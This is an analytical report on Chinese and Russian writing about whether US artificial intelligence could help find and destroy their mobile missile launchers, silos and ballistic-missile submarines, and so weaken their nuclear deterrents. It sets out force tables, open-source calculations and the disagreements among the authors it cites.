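# Chinese and Russian strategic writing on AI as a threat to their nuclear deterrents

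## How nuclear forces survive and whose writing counts as evidence

Nuclear deterrence between major powers depends on the threat of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an enemy's first strike and still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and an enemy who believes this has little reason to strike. Over roughly the past decade, Chinese and Russian officers, officials and scholars have debated whether US artificial intelligence could weaken their countries' second-strike capability by finding hidden missiles, guiding weapons to them, or disrupting the systems that carry the order to fire. Much more Chinese than Russian writing on AI is public, so statements about Russian opinion rest on fewer authors.

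### What an attacker would have to do

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. To disarm the opponent, the attacker has to locate the weapons, track them until its own missiles arrive, destroy them, and shoot down whatever the opponent launches in reply. Survivability is the likelihood that enough weapons, and the means to command them, survive all this. How many are enough is a political judgement, because ten surviving warheads might deter one government but not another.

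A state can launch its nuclear weapons while an attack is still in the air, which is called launch on warning. Otherwise, it has three ways to protect them, which Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, call hardening, concealment and redundancy. Hardening means putting a missile in a reinforced silo or a tunnel under a mountain, so that only a powerful or very accurate hit destroys it. Hardening does not hide the missile, and outside analysts count Chinese silos on commercial satellite images.

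Road-mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry and fire ballistic missiles, survive by moving and hiding. SSBNs, which are nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, also survive by hiding. Both are vulnerable once found. Much of the argument about AI concerns them, because hiding works only as long as the other side cannot sort its intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) data fast enough to find them.

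Redundancy, or having more launchers, raises the chance that some survive an attack. Suppose each launcher has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, independent of the others. With 20 launchers, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 100 launchers it is over 99 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If an attacker learns to tell a missile truck from an ordinary lorry, the method may work against every truck in the fleet, and then 100 launchers are hardly safer than 20. A sensor that finds trucks doesn't help find submarines, so a country has reason to own several kinds of weapon.

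### What China and Russia rely on

China publishes no figures for its nuclear forces, so the best open counts come from outside. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put the stockpile at about 620 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. The same team, at the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that Russia had 4,400 as of March 2026, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The launcher counts below follow the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), with missile types added up by how they are based. ICBMs are intercontinental ballistic missiles.

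| | China, mid-2026 | Russia, March 2026 | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 343, many perhaps empty | 126 | Hardening, numbers |
| Road-mobile ICBM launchers | 132 | 198 | Concealment |
| SSBNs | 6, with 72 missile tubes | 13, with 208 missile tubes | Concealment |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 20 | 60 | Dispersal, early take-off |
| Warheads in the stockpile | about 620 | about 4,400 | |
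| Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | perhaps 34 | about 1,796 | |

Most of China's silos are among the 320 it has been building in three desert fields since March 2020. They are about three kilometres apart, and Kristensen and colleagues judge them to be beyond the reach of US conventional cruise missiles. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 now hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in commercial imagery, but say it may have happened unobserved. China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and has a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach Guam but not the US mainland.

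The two countries differ most in the last row of the table. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from its missiles, and the Central Military Commission, the top military command body, would release them in a crisis. A Chinese second strike therefore requires the storage sites, the units that move the warheads and the command links between them to survive, as well as the launchers. Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack without a preceding crisis is unlikely, and expect that rising tension would give China time to join warheads to missiles. They also call it impossible for even a large nuclear power to stop China retaliating with at least some missiles, because the launchers can shelter in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas. Their judgement is about China's current force, while Chinese authors who worry about AI are mostly worried about a future force.

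China's six submarines do less to help its nuclear forces survive than one might expect from their number. At least one is at sea from time to time, but satellite images showed all six in port or at the shipyard on 8 March 2026.

Russia keeps its silo-based and submarine missiles armed and ready to launch within minutes, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Its bombers park on airfields and do not normally carry their weapons. Ukrainian drones are believed to have destroyed seven bombers in June 2025. Figures for Russia's forces are becoming less reliable because Moscow last supplied data under New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, in September 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

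China felt the effects of US advances earlier than Russia because its nuclear force was much smaller and less capable. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China's whole stockpile was in the low 200s of warheads. China's first solid-fuel road-mobile ICBM, introduced in 2006, could not at that time reach the continental United States from the areas where China deployed it. An attack that destroyed 95 per cent of 200 warheads would leave ten, and a modest missile defence might be able to stop most of them. The same attack on Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads would leave about 90. This calculation is crude, since one launcher can carry several warheads and no attack works equally well against silos and submarines, but it shows why the same improvement in US sensors or interceptors would reduce China's margin of safety first. Russia's leaders have long believed that US missile defence will one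 day threaten their ability to retaliate, but their larger arsenal has allowed them to wait longer.

### Stability and the promise not to go first

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability holds when neither side would gain by striking first in a confrontation, and arms race stability holds when neither would gain by enlarging its arsenal. Better US tools for finding missiles could damage both, whatever Washington intends to do with those tools. A government that expects to lose its missiles is tempted to use them in a crisis and to build more in peacetime.

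*PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (Kaufman and Waidelich, 2023), a study of about four dozen Chinese-language texts, finds that Chinese authors define the term in much the same way but add a theory of unequal powers. They describe relations with the United States as "asymmetric strategic stability," meaning that the two sides' forces differ greatly in size, yet neither side can prevent the other's nuclear retaliation. In their view, this lasts only while the stronger side refrains from undermining the weaker side's second strike; otherwise, the weaker side has to build up its forces.

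On that view, new US capabilities for tracking mobile missiles breach the arrangement even if Washington wants them for other purposes, and Chinese silos repair it. Senior US officials have read the same silos as an attempt to match the United States. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence of coming parity, and note that even the Pentagon's highest past projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current US stockpile. The motive is not clear from the numbers alone, though, and Kristensen and colleagues suspect a mixture of reasons, including protection against a first strike, missile defence and national prestige.

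China's declared policy is "no first use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances", and it has kept some form of this promise since its first test in 1964. The policy depends heavily on survivability, because a state that has promised not to strike first needs weapons that can survive an attack. It also has a weakness that matters for AI. Strategic non-nuclear weapons, meaning conventional, cyber or other weapons able to achieve strategic effects, could damage China's nuclear forces without a nuclear explosion, and it is unclear whether the promise would still bind China if they did. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said in private that their country reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces, but find little evidence that Beijing has abandoned the policy.

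Russia makes no such promise. In 2024 President Putin's government published five conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. One is reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Another is action against critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response, which includes a non-nuclear attack on the deterrent. Chinese policy is ambiguous about such an attack.

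### Who is writing, and for whom

A claim about US satellites should carry more weight in a presidential decree than in a lecturer's essay. Official white papers, doctrine and strategies carry the most weight because they show what a government is willing to be held to, but they contain little detail about AI. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, point out that China has published no strategic document devoted to military AI. Its 2015 and 2019 defence papers only briefly mention the move toward "intelligentized warfare", the Chinese military's term for war in which AI is built into sensing, decision and weapons. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces in 2022.

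The *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that China's National Defence University produces for officers, ranks below these. It is a good guide to what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) teaches, but it does not commit the leadership to anything.

Signed articles in the military press come next, in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, and *Military Thought*, the journal of the Russian General Staff. An editor employed by the military has approved each article, but it is still one author's view, so the author's post matters. Vasily Burenok, who has written on AI for *Military Thought*, deserves more attention than most contributors because he heads a defence research institute and is president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences.

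Papers from defence universities and military institutes rank a step lower. They are often the most technical, though some read like coursework. Civilian academics come next, followed by think tanks and papers in English for foreign readers. Two Russian examples of this last kind come from the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow. Pavel Karasev (2020) wrote about AI and strategic stability, and Dmitry Stefanovich wrote about AI in the Russian armed forces, including the nuclear forces.

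This ranking by authority is almost the reverse of a ranking by usefulness, because the official texts contain the least about whether US AI could find Chinese or Russian missiles and the academic texts contain the most. The ranking also works differently in the two countries. Puranen and Kukkola explain that China's Communist Party and the PLA define the approved understanding of how warfare is changing, while Russian military writers argue over rival terms. If ten Chinese officers use the same phrase about intelligentized warfare, they may be repeating one official definition rather than giving ten separate opinions. Puranen and Kukkola also warn that debates among Russian military scholars do not entirely match how the defence ministry prepares for war.

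Much of this material is gathered in two literature surveys from November 2023, both commissioned by the European Leadership Network, a London-based group of former and serving officials and experts. For the Chinese survey, Su and Yuan, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, printed dozens of passages by missile engineers, PLA analysts and university scholars, in Chinese with English translations. These writers disagree openly about whether AI threatens nuclear deterrence, which makes the collection more useful than a digest would be. Su and Yuan call their review careful but not exhaustive, and note that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command remains focused on China's competitors, with little about China itself.

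Oleg Shakirov compiled the Russian counterpart, the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). He drew on two groups of authors who "only occasionally overlap". Most of the material on early warning and the command of nuclear forces came from military journals, while most of the material on strategic stability came from international-relations journals. A claim in the survey that AI could upset the nuclear balance is therefore more likely to come from a civilian scholar than from an officer who works with missiles. Shakirov also found concern in the Russian literature that AI-enabled drones could target nuclear forces or their command infrastructure.

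### Four traps

Chinese and Russian authors often learn about US programmes from articles in English and repeat the articles' worries as well as their facts. Western analysts then quote the result as proof of what Beijing or Moscow fears. Su and Yuan reproduce a case from June 2020, in which two PLA analysts, Wen Lihao and Long Kun, listed ways AI might serve nuclear forces, from better command systems to better missile tracking. Their list follows a 2019 article by James Johnson in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. It is fair evidence that two Chinese military authors found Johnson's account worth passing on, but it is weak evidence of an independent Chinese assessment and adds nothing to what Johnson wrote about US capabilities. A text deserves more weight when it contains something the foreign source lacks, such as an objection or a calculation about Chinese launchers.

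China tightly controls what is published about its arsenal, and its government has barely acknowledged its three silo fields, which are visible in satellite images. An officer who thought Chinese launchers were easy to find could hardly publish his reasons. He could write instead about the vulnerability of "nuclear states" in general, or about what the Americans are building, as much of the literature does. So if an author doesn't mention a weakness, or says the forces are safe, that is poor evidence that he sees no weakness. The Russian record has a further gap, because Kristensen and colleagues report that the Russian state cut off access to several previously open websites after it invaded Ukraine.

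Some authors may write to influence policy as well as to describe a threat. An English-language warning that US technology endangers stability may be sincere, but it also supports a diplomatic case for limiting that technology. A missile officer who describes a grave threat to launchers helps justify building more of them. States can also have an incentive to play down the threat, because sounding sure that their weapons will survive can help deter an attack. These motives are hard to document in any single text. Comparing what an author writes in Chinese or Russian with what the same author writes in English can help, as can noting when someone argues against the interest of their own service. The same caution applies to American assessments. Kristensen and colleagues observe that the US military tends to favour worst-case estimates when its assessments inform policy.

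Most readers outside China and Russia see only the writing that someone has chosen and translated. Kaufman and Waidelich worked under a US federal contract and picked texts that they judged to reflect the tone and range of the debate. The US State Department's arms control bureau paid for the project that produced Su and Yuan's survey. Burenok's April 2021 article in *Military Thought* reached many English readers through Anya Fink's review, *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (NATO Defense College, 2021). None of this makes the translations wrong, but a funder who worries about Chinese nuclear strategy will pay for texts about it, and an article that dismisses the subject in a paragraph is unlikely to be translated. The share of translated authors who sound alarmed is therefore a poor guide to the share of the PLA that is alarmed.

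## Finding missile launchers on land

Several Chinese authors who think AI endangers their country's second-strike capability start with its road-mobile launchers, which depend on hiding. Two Shanghai academics, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, give one of the fullest recent statements of this view in *The Impact of the US AI Militarization on China-US Strategic Stability* (2025), published in *Global Review*, a journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. They argue that Washington has let AI spread from its conventional weapons into its nuclear operations, from surveillance to the delivery of warheads.

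### From an image to an aim point

Ding and Jiang organise their account around the OODA loop, an American model of combat in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side gains the advantage. For an attacker hunting a launcher, the loop consists of five tasks. Satellites, drones, ground sensors and communications intercepts supply images and signals. Software sorts this material because there is far too much for analysts to read in time. It identifies an object as a launcher or detects a change at a known base. It uses earlier sightings to estimate the launcher's usual routes and predict where it will be next. It then sends that position to a weapon.

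The attacker has to complete all five tasks for each launcher. If each task succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the attacker would get a weapon to about six launchers in ten.

Ding and Jiang's example of sorting is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 to analyse large amounts of video automatically. For recognition, they cite a University of Missouri team that trained a deep-learning program to pick out suspected Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images. For prediction, they cite a series of US exercises called the Global Information Dominance Experiment, which they say included forecasting the movements of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads. They also cite a June 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme that uses AI to anticipate nuclear missile launches. In their most alarming example, an RQ-170 stealth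 drone secretly drops sensors near missile bases, and a computer system combines the sensor data into a constantly updated picture of where mobile missiles are and how they patrol.

None of this shows that the United States can track a Chinese launcher. Software can learn the layout of a fixed air-defence site, but a launcher moves and resembles other trucks. Analysing video requires a camera overhead, which is hard to arrange above a country with modern air defences. Outsiders can hardly check a press report about a secret programme. The passage on the RQ-170 relies on a 2015 academic article by two Americans, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, which predates Project Maven, so it doesn't cover what AI has added since.

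The evidence is also mostly second-hand. Of the five sources behind these examples, four are in English, and the fifth is a *PLA Daily* article about Project Maven. Ding and Jiang apply the material to China, but they do not estimate how many Chinese launchers the United States could find. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) attributes to Beijing the view that US surveillance with AI could detect Chinese launch facilities on land and at sea, citing Ding and Jiang. This claim rests on the same American sources, so the brief is not independent evidence. The worry is older than both texts, however, as Yuan also cites Chinese articles from 2019 and 2020 on the risk that AI will help an enemy search for, track and target nuclear weapons.

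### How fast the trail goes cold

A sighting loses value quickly because the launcher keeps moving. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher, which then drives off at 40 km/h in an unknown direction. After 15 minutes it could be anywhere within 10 km, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After 3 minutes the circle has a radius of 2 km and an area of 12.6 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so cutting the delay to a fifth cuts the area to a twenty-fifth.

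The Chinese worry about AI is well founded, since software can remove much of the delay between a sighting and a decision. In a passage about pressure on commanders, Ding and Jiang mention a Carnegie Mellon University team that used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

However, a launcher can still move while the weapon is on its way. Well before the present wave of AI, Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calculated how many warheads the United States would need to destroy a moving DF-31, a Chinese road-mobile ICBM. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, assumed that the United States knew the launcher's position when it fired a submarine-launched missile from 4,000 km away. The missile takes 14 minutes, or 0.23 hours, to arrive, so a launcher moving at *v* km/h could be anywhere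 on the roads within a circle of radius 0.23*v* km. China then had an average of 0.17 km of standard road per square kilometre of land, so the circle contains 0.17 × π × (0.23*v*)² km of road. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher up to 2.875 km away, so each warhead covers 5.75 km of road. Dividing the length of road by 5.75 gives the number of warheads required, about 0.0049*v*². Where roads are very dense, the attacker has to cover the whole circle and needs about twice as many.

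| Launcher speed | Warheads per launcher, average roads | Warheads per launcher, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Li thought 90 km/h would be technically challenging for such a heavy vehicle. He assumed a force of 20 launchers and concluded that several hundred warheads would have a strong chance of destroying all of them. At the time, the United States had 1,632 such warheads on its submarines. He had also made assumptions that favoured China, such as that every launcher was already moving when the Americans fired. Driving away is therefore not a reliable defence once the enemy has located a launcher, so launchers have to avoid being located.

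Putting the Carnegie Mellon times into Li's formula gives another rough illustration of what AI could add. If the attacker needs 20 minutes to decide and 14 minutes to strike, a launcher at 40 km/h has 34 minutes to move, and destroying it takes about 48 warheads. If the decision takes 20 seconds, the number falls to eight or nine. Faster software cannot reduce it much further because almost all the remaining delay is the missile's flight. To shrink the target area to the 3-minute circle, the attacker needs a weapon that is already close by or one that can take a new aim point in flight.

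### Keeping hold of a moving truck

If China moves its launchers in peacetime and hides them again, the attacker has to follow them from one hiding place to the next. Li tested whether the United States could do this with Space Radar, a planned constellation which he assumed would have 21 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 km. Unlike cameras, radar works at night and through cloud. It picks out moving vehicles because their motion towards or away from the satellite slightly changes the frequency of the echo.

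Ordinary surroundings would often interrupt this tracking. On a street with three-storey buildings three metres from the truck, the radar could detect the truck only while the satellite was between 51 and 70 degrees above the horizon, so its chance of detection would be less than one in four. At lower angles the buildings block the beam, and at higher angles the echo from the ground swamps the signal. Li estimated that the radar would have almost no chance of detecting the truck on a tree-lined road.

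A truck also disappears from the radar when it drives across the line of sight, because it is moving neither towards the satellite nor away from it. Li calculated that each disappearance would last between 36 and 100 seconds, in which a truck at 20 km/h would cover 200 to 560 metres. This happens at almost every turn. If the turn is at a busy junction, the radar then detects a group of vehicles and cannot distinguish the launcher from the others.

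China could also enclose the truck in a flat-sided cover that reflects radar away from the satellite. Radar engineers express the strength of a target's reflection as an area. Li put an uncovered launcher at 10 square metres, and found that lowering this to 2 would raise the number of satellites the United States needed from 21 to 50, and lowering it to 0.2 would raise the number to 200. He concluded that the radar could not follow Chinese launchers constantly if China took simple countermeasures like these, and that neither country could be fully confident of an advantage.

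AI helps with some of these obstacles more than others. Software that compares size, speed and habitual routes might be much better at working out which vehicle left the junction than the tracking methods Li had in mind, which carried a predicted track down every road out of it. But when trees or buildings block the radar, no echo comes back for the software to analyse. Li noted that the remedy is more satellites looking from more angles, but he thought the cost prohibitive. Washington later cancelled Space Radar, but satellites have become much cheaper since 2007, and a constellation of 50 or 200 no longer looks unreasonably expensive. Some of the danger that Chinese authors attribute to AI may instead come from the number of sensors in orbit.

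### A thousand wrong trucks

Launchers are also rare, so even an accurate classifier (software that sorts images into categories) can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 launchers are on the road among a million ordinary trucks, and a classifier detects 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes only 0.1 per cent of the trucks for launchers. It would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 trucks, so only about one alarm in eleven would be right. At Li's rate of eight warheads per target, an attacker who fired at every alarm would use nearly 9,000 warheads.

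A second look helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. The 1,000 false alarms would then fall to one, though one more launcher would be missed. But such errors are seldom independent, since a crane lorry that resembles a launcher will still resemble one when checked again. China could also build decoy launchers, as Li suggested. The DF-31 was already quite hard to pick out in traffic. Li estimated that the loaded vehicle weighed 55.7 tonnes, just under the limit for ordinary Chinese semi-trailers, and he suspected that the designers had shrunk the missile for this reason.

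The attacker can respond by searching fewer trucks. If intelligence about garrisons and suitable roads cuts the search from a million vehicles to 10,000, the same classifier raises only about ten false alarms. Much of what AI can achieve therefore depends on older kinds of intelligence, such as agents and intercepted radio traffic, and a country hiding its launchers has to defeat these as well as the classifier.

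### Whether better searching weakens deterrence

Ding and Jiang argue that AI could tilt the balance between attack and defence towards the United States and make a pre-emptive nuclear strike more tempting. They expect AI to improve the guidance, endurance and decision speed of US nuclear weapons and the aircraft that carry them. They also expect it to weaken Chinese retaliation, because AI-assisted ISR could make missile bases and submarines easier to find and destroy. AI would also strengthen US defence against any missiles China still managed to launch.

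The evidence for the three parts of the argument is uneven. To show that US attack capabilities are getting stronger, Ding and Jiang cite an AI-flown F-16, the new B-21 bomber and a tanker drone that refuelled a Navy F/A-18F. They count the F/A-18F among aircraft that might carry nuclear weapons, but US carrier aircraft have had no nuclear role since the 1990s. None of these examples makes a disarming strike much easier. The argument rests mainly on its second part, the weakening of China's ability to retaliate, which depends on whether the United States can find the launchers.

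Software built to hunt conventionally armed DF-26 missiles during a conventional war would also find the nuclear-armed ones. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, studied Chinese-language debates on nuclear strategy and found that U.S. and Chinese conventional and nuclear forces are becoming entangled in this way, and that each side's precautions alarm the other.

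Ding and Jiang see two further dangers. In a crisis, US commanders short of time might trust an AI system despite its weaknesses. It has had few real nuclear crises to learn from, an enemy can deceive it with false radar signals, and it cannot reliably distinguish a conventional attack from one aimed at nuclear facilities. In peacetime, AI would make an arms race harder to stop. Inspectors can count missiles and launchers, but a classifier is software that can run in an ordinary data centre and improve within months. China has to guess how well the United States can search, and may build up its forces for the worst case. Ding and Jiang want China to respond with both its own military AI and international rules.

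Five years earlier, two Beijing scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* (2020). They accept that AI makes conventional forces more effective by lowering the cost of drones, speeding up decisions and letting groups of weapons keep fighting after losing some members. They think this may even steady relations between China and the United States, because each could more surely destroy the bases and radars on which the other's forces depend. But they deny that the same holds for nuclear forces, and they reject a warning by another Chinese analyst, Luo Xi, that better surveillance could undermine nuclear retaliation.

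Jia and Wang argue in part that AI can process only the signals a sensor receives, so better processing doesn't help when physics or deception keeps a signal from reaching the sensor. They take the point about missing data and deliberate deception from a 2018 study by RAND, a US research organisation. Reassuring Chinese writing on AI can therefore draw on American sources, as alarmed Chinese writing does.

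Jia and Wang also doubt that the attacker could destroy what it found. Drones with conventional explosives cannot break a hardened silo, and drones with nuclear warheads would still be less effective than ballistic missiles because of their limited range. Launchers are hidden in tunnels under mountains deep inside the country, where it would be hard for drones to locate and destroy all of them. Jia and Wang conclude that better ISR does not make any great power's nuclear arsenal, large or small, significantly less survivable. Neither side therefore gains a reason to strike first or needs to adopt launch on warning.

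This argument works well against drones but less well against nuclear missiles guided by AI. A silo that withstands a drone may not withstand an accurate nuclear warhead, and Li's figures show that a launcher in the open cannot outrun enough of them. Tunnels and distance still give launchers considerable protection while they stay inside, but they have to come out to disperse or, in many cases, to fire. Watching a known, fixed tunnel entrance is far easier than searching a million trucks. Jia and Wang were also describing the AI of 2020, which they thought suited only to tasks with clear rules, though they allowed for sudden leaps in the technology. Their description of AI is now out of date, but their point about missing signals is still relevant.

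Both pairs of authors accept that software can recognise objects in images. They differ over whether sensors will supply the images and whether weapons can reach the targets, which progress in AI alone does not settle. There may also be fewer Chinese sceptics than there appear to be. In a 2025 overview for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, Alex Lewis Richter reported that Chinese experts still disagreed about AI-enabled conventional threats to the nuclear force, but his source for the sceptics was Jia and Wang's 2020 article.

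### How much doubt is enough

Jia and Wang stress that an attacker would struggle to destroy every launcher. China has long relied on a similar standard for deterrence, which Wu Riqiang, of Renmin University in Beijing, calls "first strike uncertainty" in *Certainty of Uncertainty*. China deters its opponent by denying it confidence that a disarming strike would completely succeed. The doubt has to be large enough to deter, and Wu later tried to measure it.

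In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) ran a simplified model of a nuclear exchange for a Soviet attack in 1984 and US attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate had been, and remained, far from assured. Since China had lived with this for decades, he inferred that its criterion for effective deterrence was very low. If Wu is right, the United States cannot use AI to take away an assured retaliation, because China never had one. But a country that relies on its opponent's doubt has reason to fear any technology that reduces the doubt, even if the technology works less well than its owners believe. Li had already raised this danger about Space Radar, warning that a claim to track launchers persistently might tempt US leaders to take risks in a crisis, and might push China to put warheads on missiles that it would otherwise move unarmed.

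*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a more recent article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and 2035. It estimates that no Chinese silo would currently survive an accurate US nuclear strike, and that only two or three would be likely to survive in 2035 even if China had filled its new silo fields with armed missiles. Mobile launchers in their peacetime garrisons would also be very vulnerable. If they had gone on high alert and dispersed to underground sites, up to 22 might survive in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads. This estimate depends on the chance of detecting a launcher, which CSIS derived from Wu's study, and assumes that US ISR continues to improve. AI could raise the chance of detection, but no public source shows by how much.

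An attack on this scale would require a very large number of warheads. China now has about 132 road-mobile ICBM launchers, compared with the 20 that Li assumed. If the United States located all of them while they were moving at 40 km/h, Li's formula implies that destroying them would take between about 1,050 and 2,100 warheads, not counting any for the silos. The United States had about 1,750 deployed warheads in 2019, according to the figures Jia and Wang cite, and CSIS assumes that it would have to keep half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. China has therefore gained some protection by building more launchers, regardless of how US sensors develop.

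Israel says it destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force, in its June 2025 campaign against Iran. CSIS reports that Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 missiles and later waves only tens. Israel had prepared for years, with spies inside Iran's military and drones smuggled into the country. The campaign shows that a determined attacker can find many launchers, which US pilots had found very hard to do in Iraq in 1991. By Israel's own figures, though, about two-thirds of the launchers survived, and Iran is smaller than China or Russia and has no nuclear weapons. Losing a third of its launchers would badly damage a conventional missile force, but a nuclear force could still retaliate with the rest.

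### The thin Russian record

Very little public Russian writing discusses AI, satellites and mobile ICBMs together. Shakirov found fear of AI-enabled drones in the Russian literature, but that fear is more about drones as weapons than about their use in finding launchers. As with Chinese silence about weaknesses, the lack of public discussion is poor evidence that Russia is confident its launchers can stay hidden.

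Li's formula also gives a rough measure of Russia's larger margin of safety. At his lower rate of eight warheads per launcher, an attacker who had located all 198 Russian road-mobile ICBM launchers on the move would need nearly 1,600 warheads for these alone. This figure assumes China's average road density, and the formula gives a lower number where launchers have fewer roads to choose from.

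## Tracking missile submarines

SSBNs are harder to find than truck-mounted missiles because light and radar waves hardly penetrate seawater. Satellites can photograph a submarine in port or on the surface, but they usually can't detect it once it dives deep. Chinese authors disagree about whether AI could make tracking submerged submarines practical. They write about both protecting China's submarines and finding American ones, since China wants to do both.

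### How a submarine gives itself away

Sound travels further through water than light or radar does, so navies mainly listen for submarines, as David Stupples, an engineering professor in London, explained in *The Conversation*. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It makes no sound, so the hunter stays hidden, but one reading gives only the direction of the noise. The hunter has to manoeuvre and take more readings to estimate the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. This works better against quiet submarines, but a submarine can generally hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so it has time to turn away.

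The other traces are weaker. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), a study of how well Chinese, Russian and US missile submarines can survive, puts the usual range for detecting a steel hull's magnetic disturbance at about one kilometre. The disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. A moving hull also leaves a wake, which can disturb the surface enough for a radar satellite to detect. But Chinese researchers who simulated this found that the chance of detection falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or when the wind is strong. Lasers fired from orbit cannot penetrate cloud, which covers between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

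Detecting submarines by sound also has limits. Stefanick reproduces a 2021 Chinese navy study's estimates of how far away US sonar could detect a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

| US passive sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

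The ranges are wide because conditions at sea vary. In the deep part of the South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Warming may make submarines even harder to hear. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that acoustic detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it modelled.

### What software could add

AI might help navies detect faint submarine sounds in background noise. A program trained on recordings learns patterns that distinguish a submarine from a freighter or a whale. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez 2026) reviews the technologies most often expected to expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. Stefanick notes that the most successful programs combine neural networks with knowledge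 of how sound moves through the ocean. These programs still perform worse as the signal weakens, and setting them to react to weaker signals causes more false alarms.

Software can also combine data from many sensors. If a seabed microphone, a ship and an aircraft each pick up something too faint to report, a program that has all their raw data may recognise a single submarine. This requires sending a lot of data over links that the defender can jam or cut. The program can also mistake a series of false contacts for a submarine's track. Above a certain density of false alarms, which depends on the system, tracking programs can fail even with unlimited computing power, so better sensors, or more of them, may matter more than better software.

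Jia and Wang, the Beijing scholars who doubt that AI threatens nuclear forces, accept that it helps with tracking submarines. They describe a US exercise in October 2017 in which sonar buoys sent their signals to an MQ-9 drone, which passed them to a ground station. An algorithm there drew up a search plan, which the station sent back to the drone. Jia and Wang think such a system could patrol continuously, and more widely and quickly than crewed aircraft.

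Third, AI contributes to uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), which could search for submarines and might be cheap enough to buy in large numbers. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the US Navy had received an extra-large UUV called Orca in November 2024 and had more than 30 other types. It said AI lets such vehicles plot their own course, adjust to currents and change the order of their tasks.

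Asia Times reports that Stupples thinks such developments could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s. Sanchez considers a threat to SSBNs highly unlikely in the coming decades. Much of the disagreement is about whether better detection by a single sensor can make it possible to search a whole sea.

### Why China's submarines may be more exposed

According to the Jamestown Foundation, a scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote in *Theory and Practice of International Relations* in December 2024 that Chinese researchers were studying AI's effect on ballistic missile submarines because China has fewer of them and they perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. Such candour about Chinese forces is rare, but Jamestown reports the claim in a single sentence, without the scholar's evidence.

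China has six SSBNs, known as the Jin class, and the United States has 14. A small fleet is not necessarily vulnerable, since Britain and France rely on four each. But if China's submarines are also noisy, a few successful hunts could remove most of the force.

The noise level of China's Jin-class missile submarines is uncertain. Stefanick cites a 2009 US naval intelligence assessment that the class was easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. A Chinese source from the early 2000s described it as about as noisy as the American Los Angeles class, and later Chinese sources describe the newer boats as quieter. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the submarines were not loud enough for the Navy to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun.

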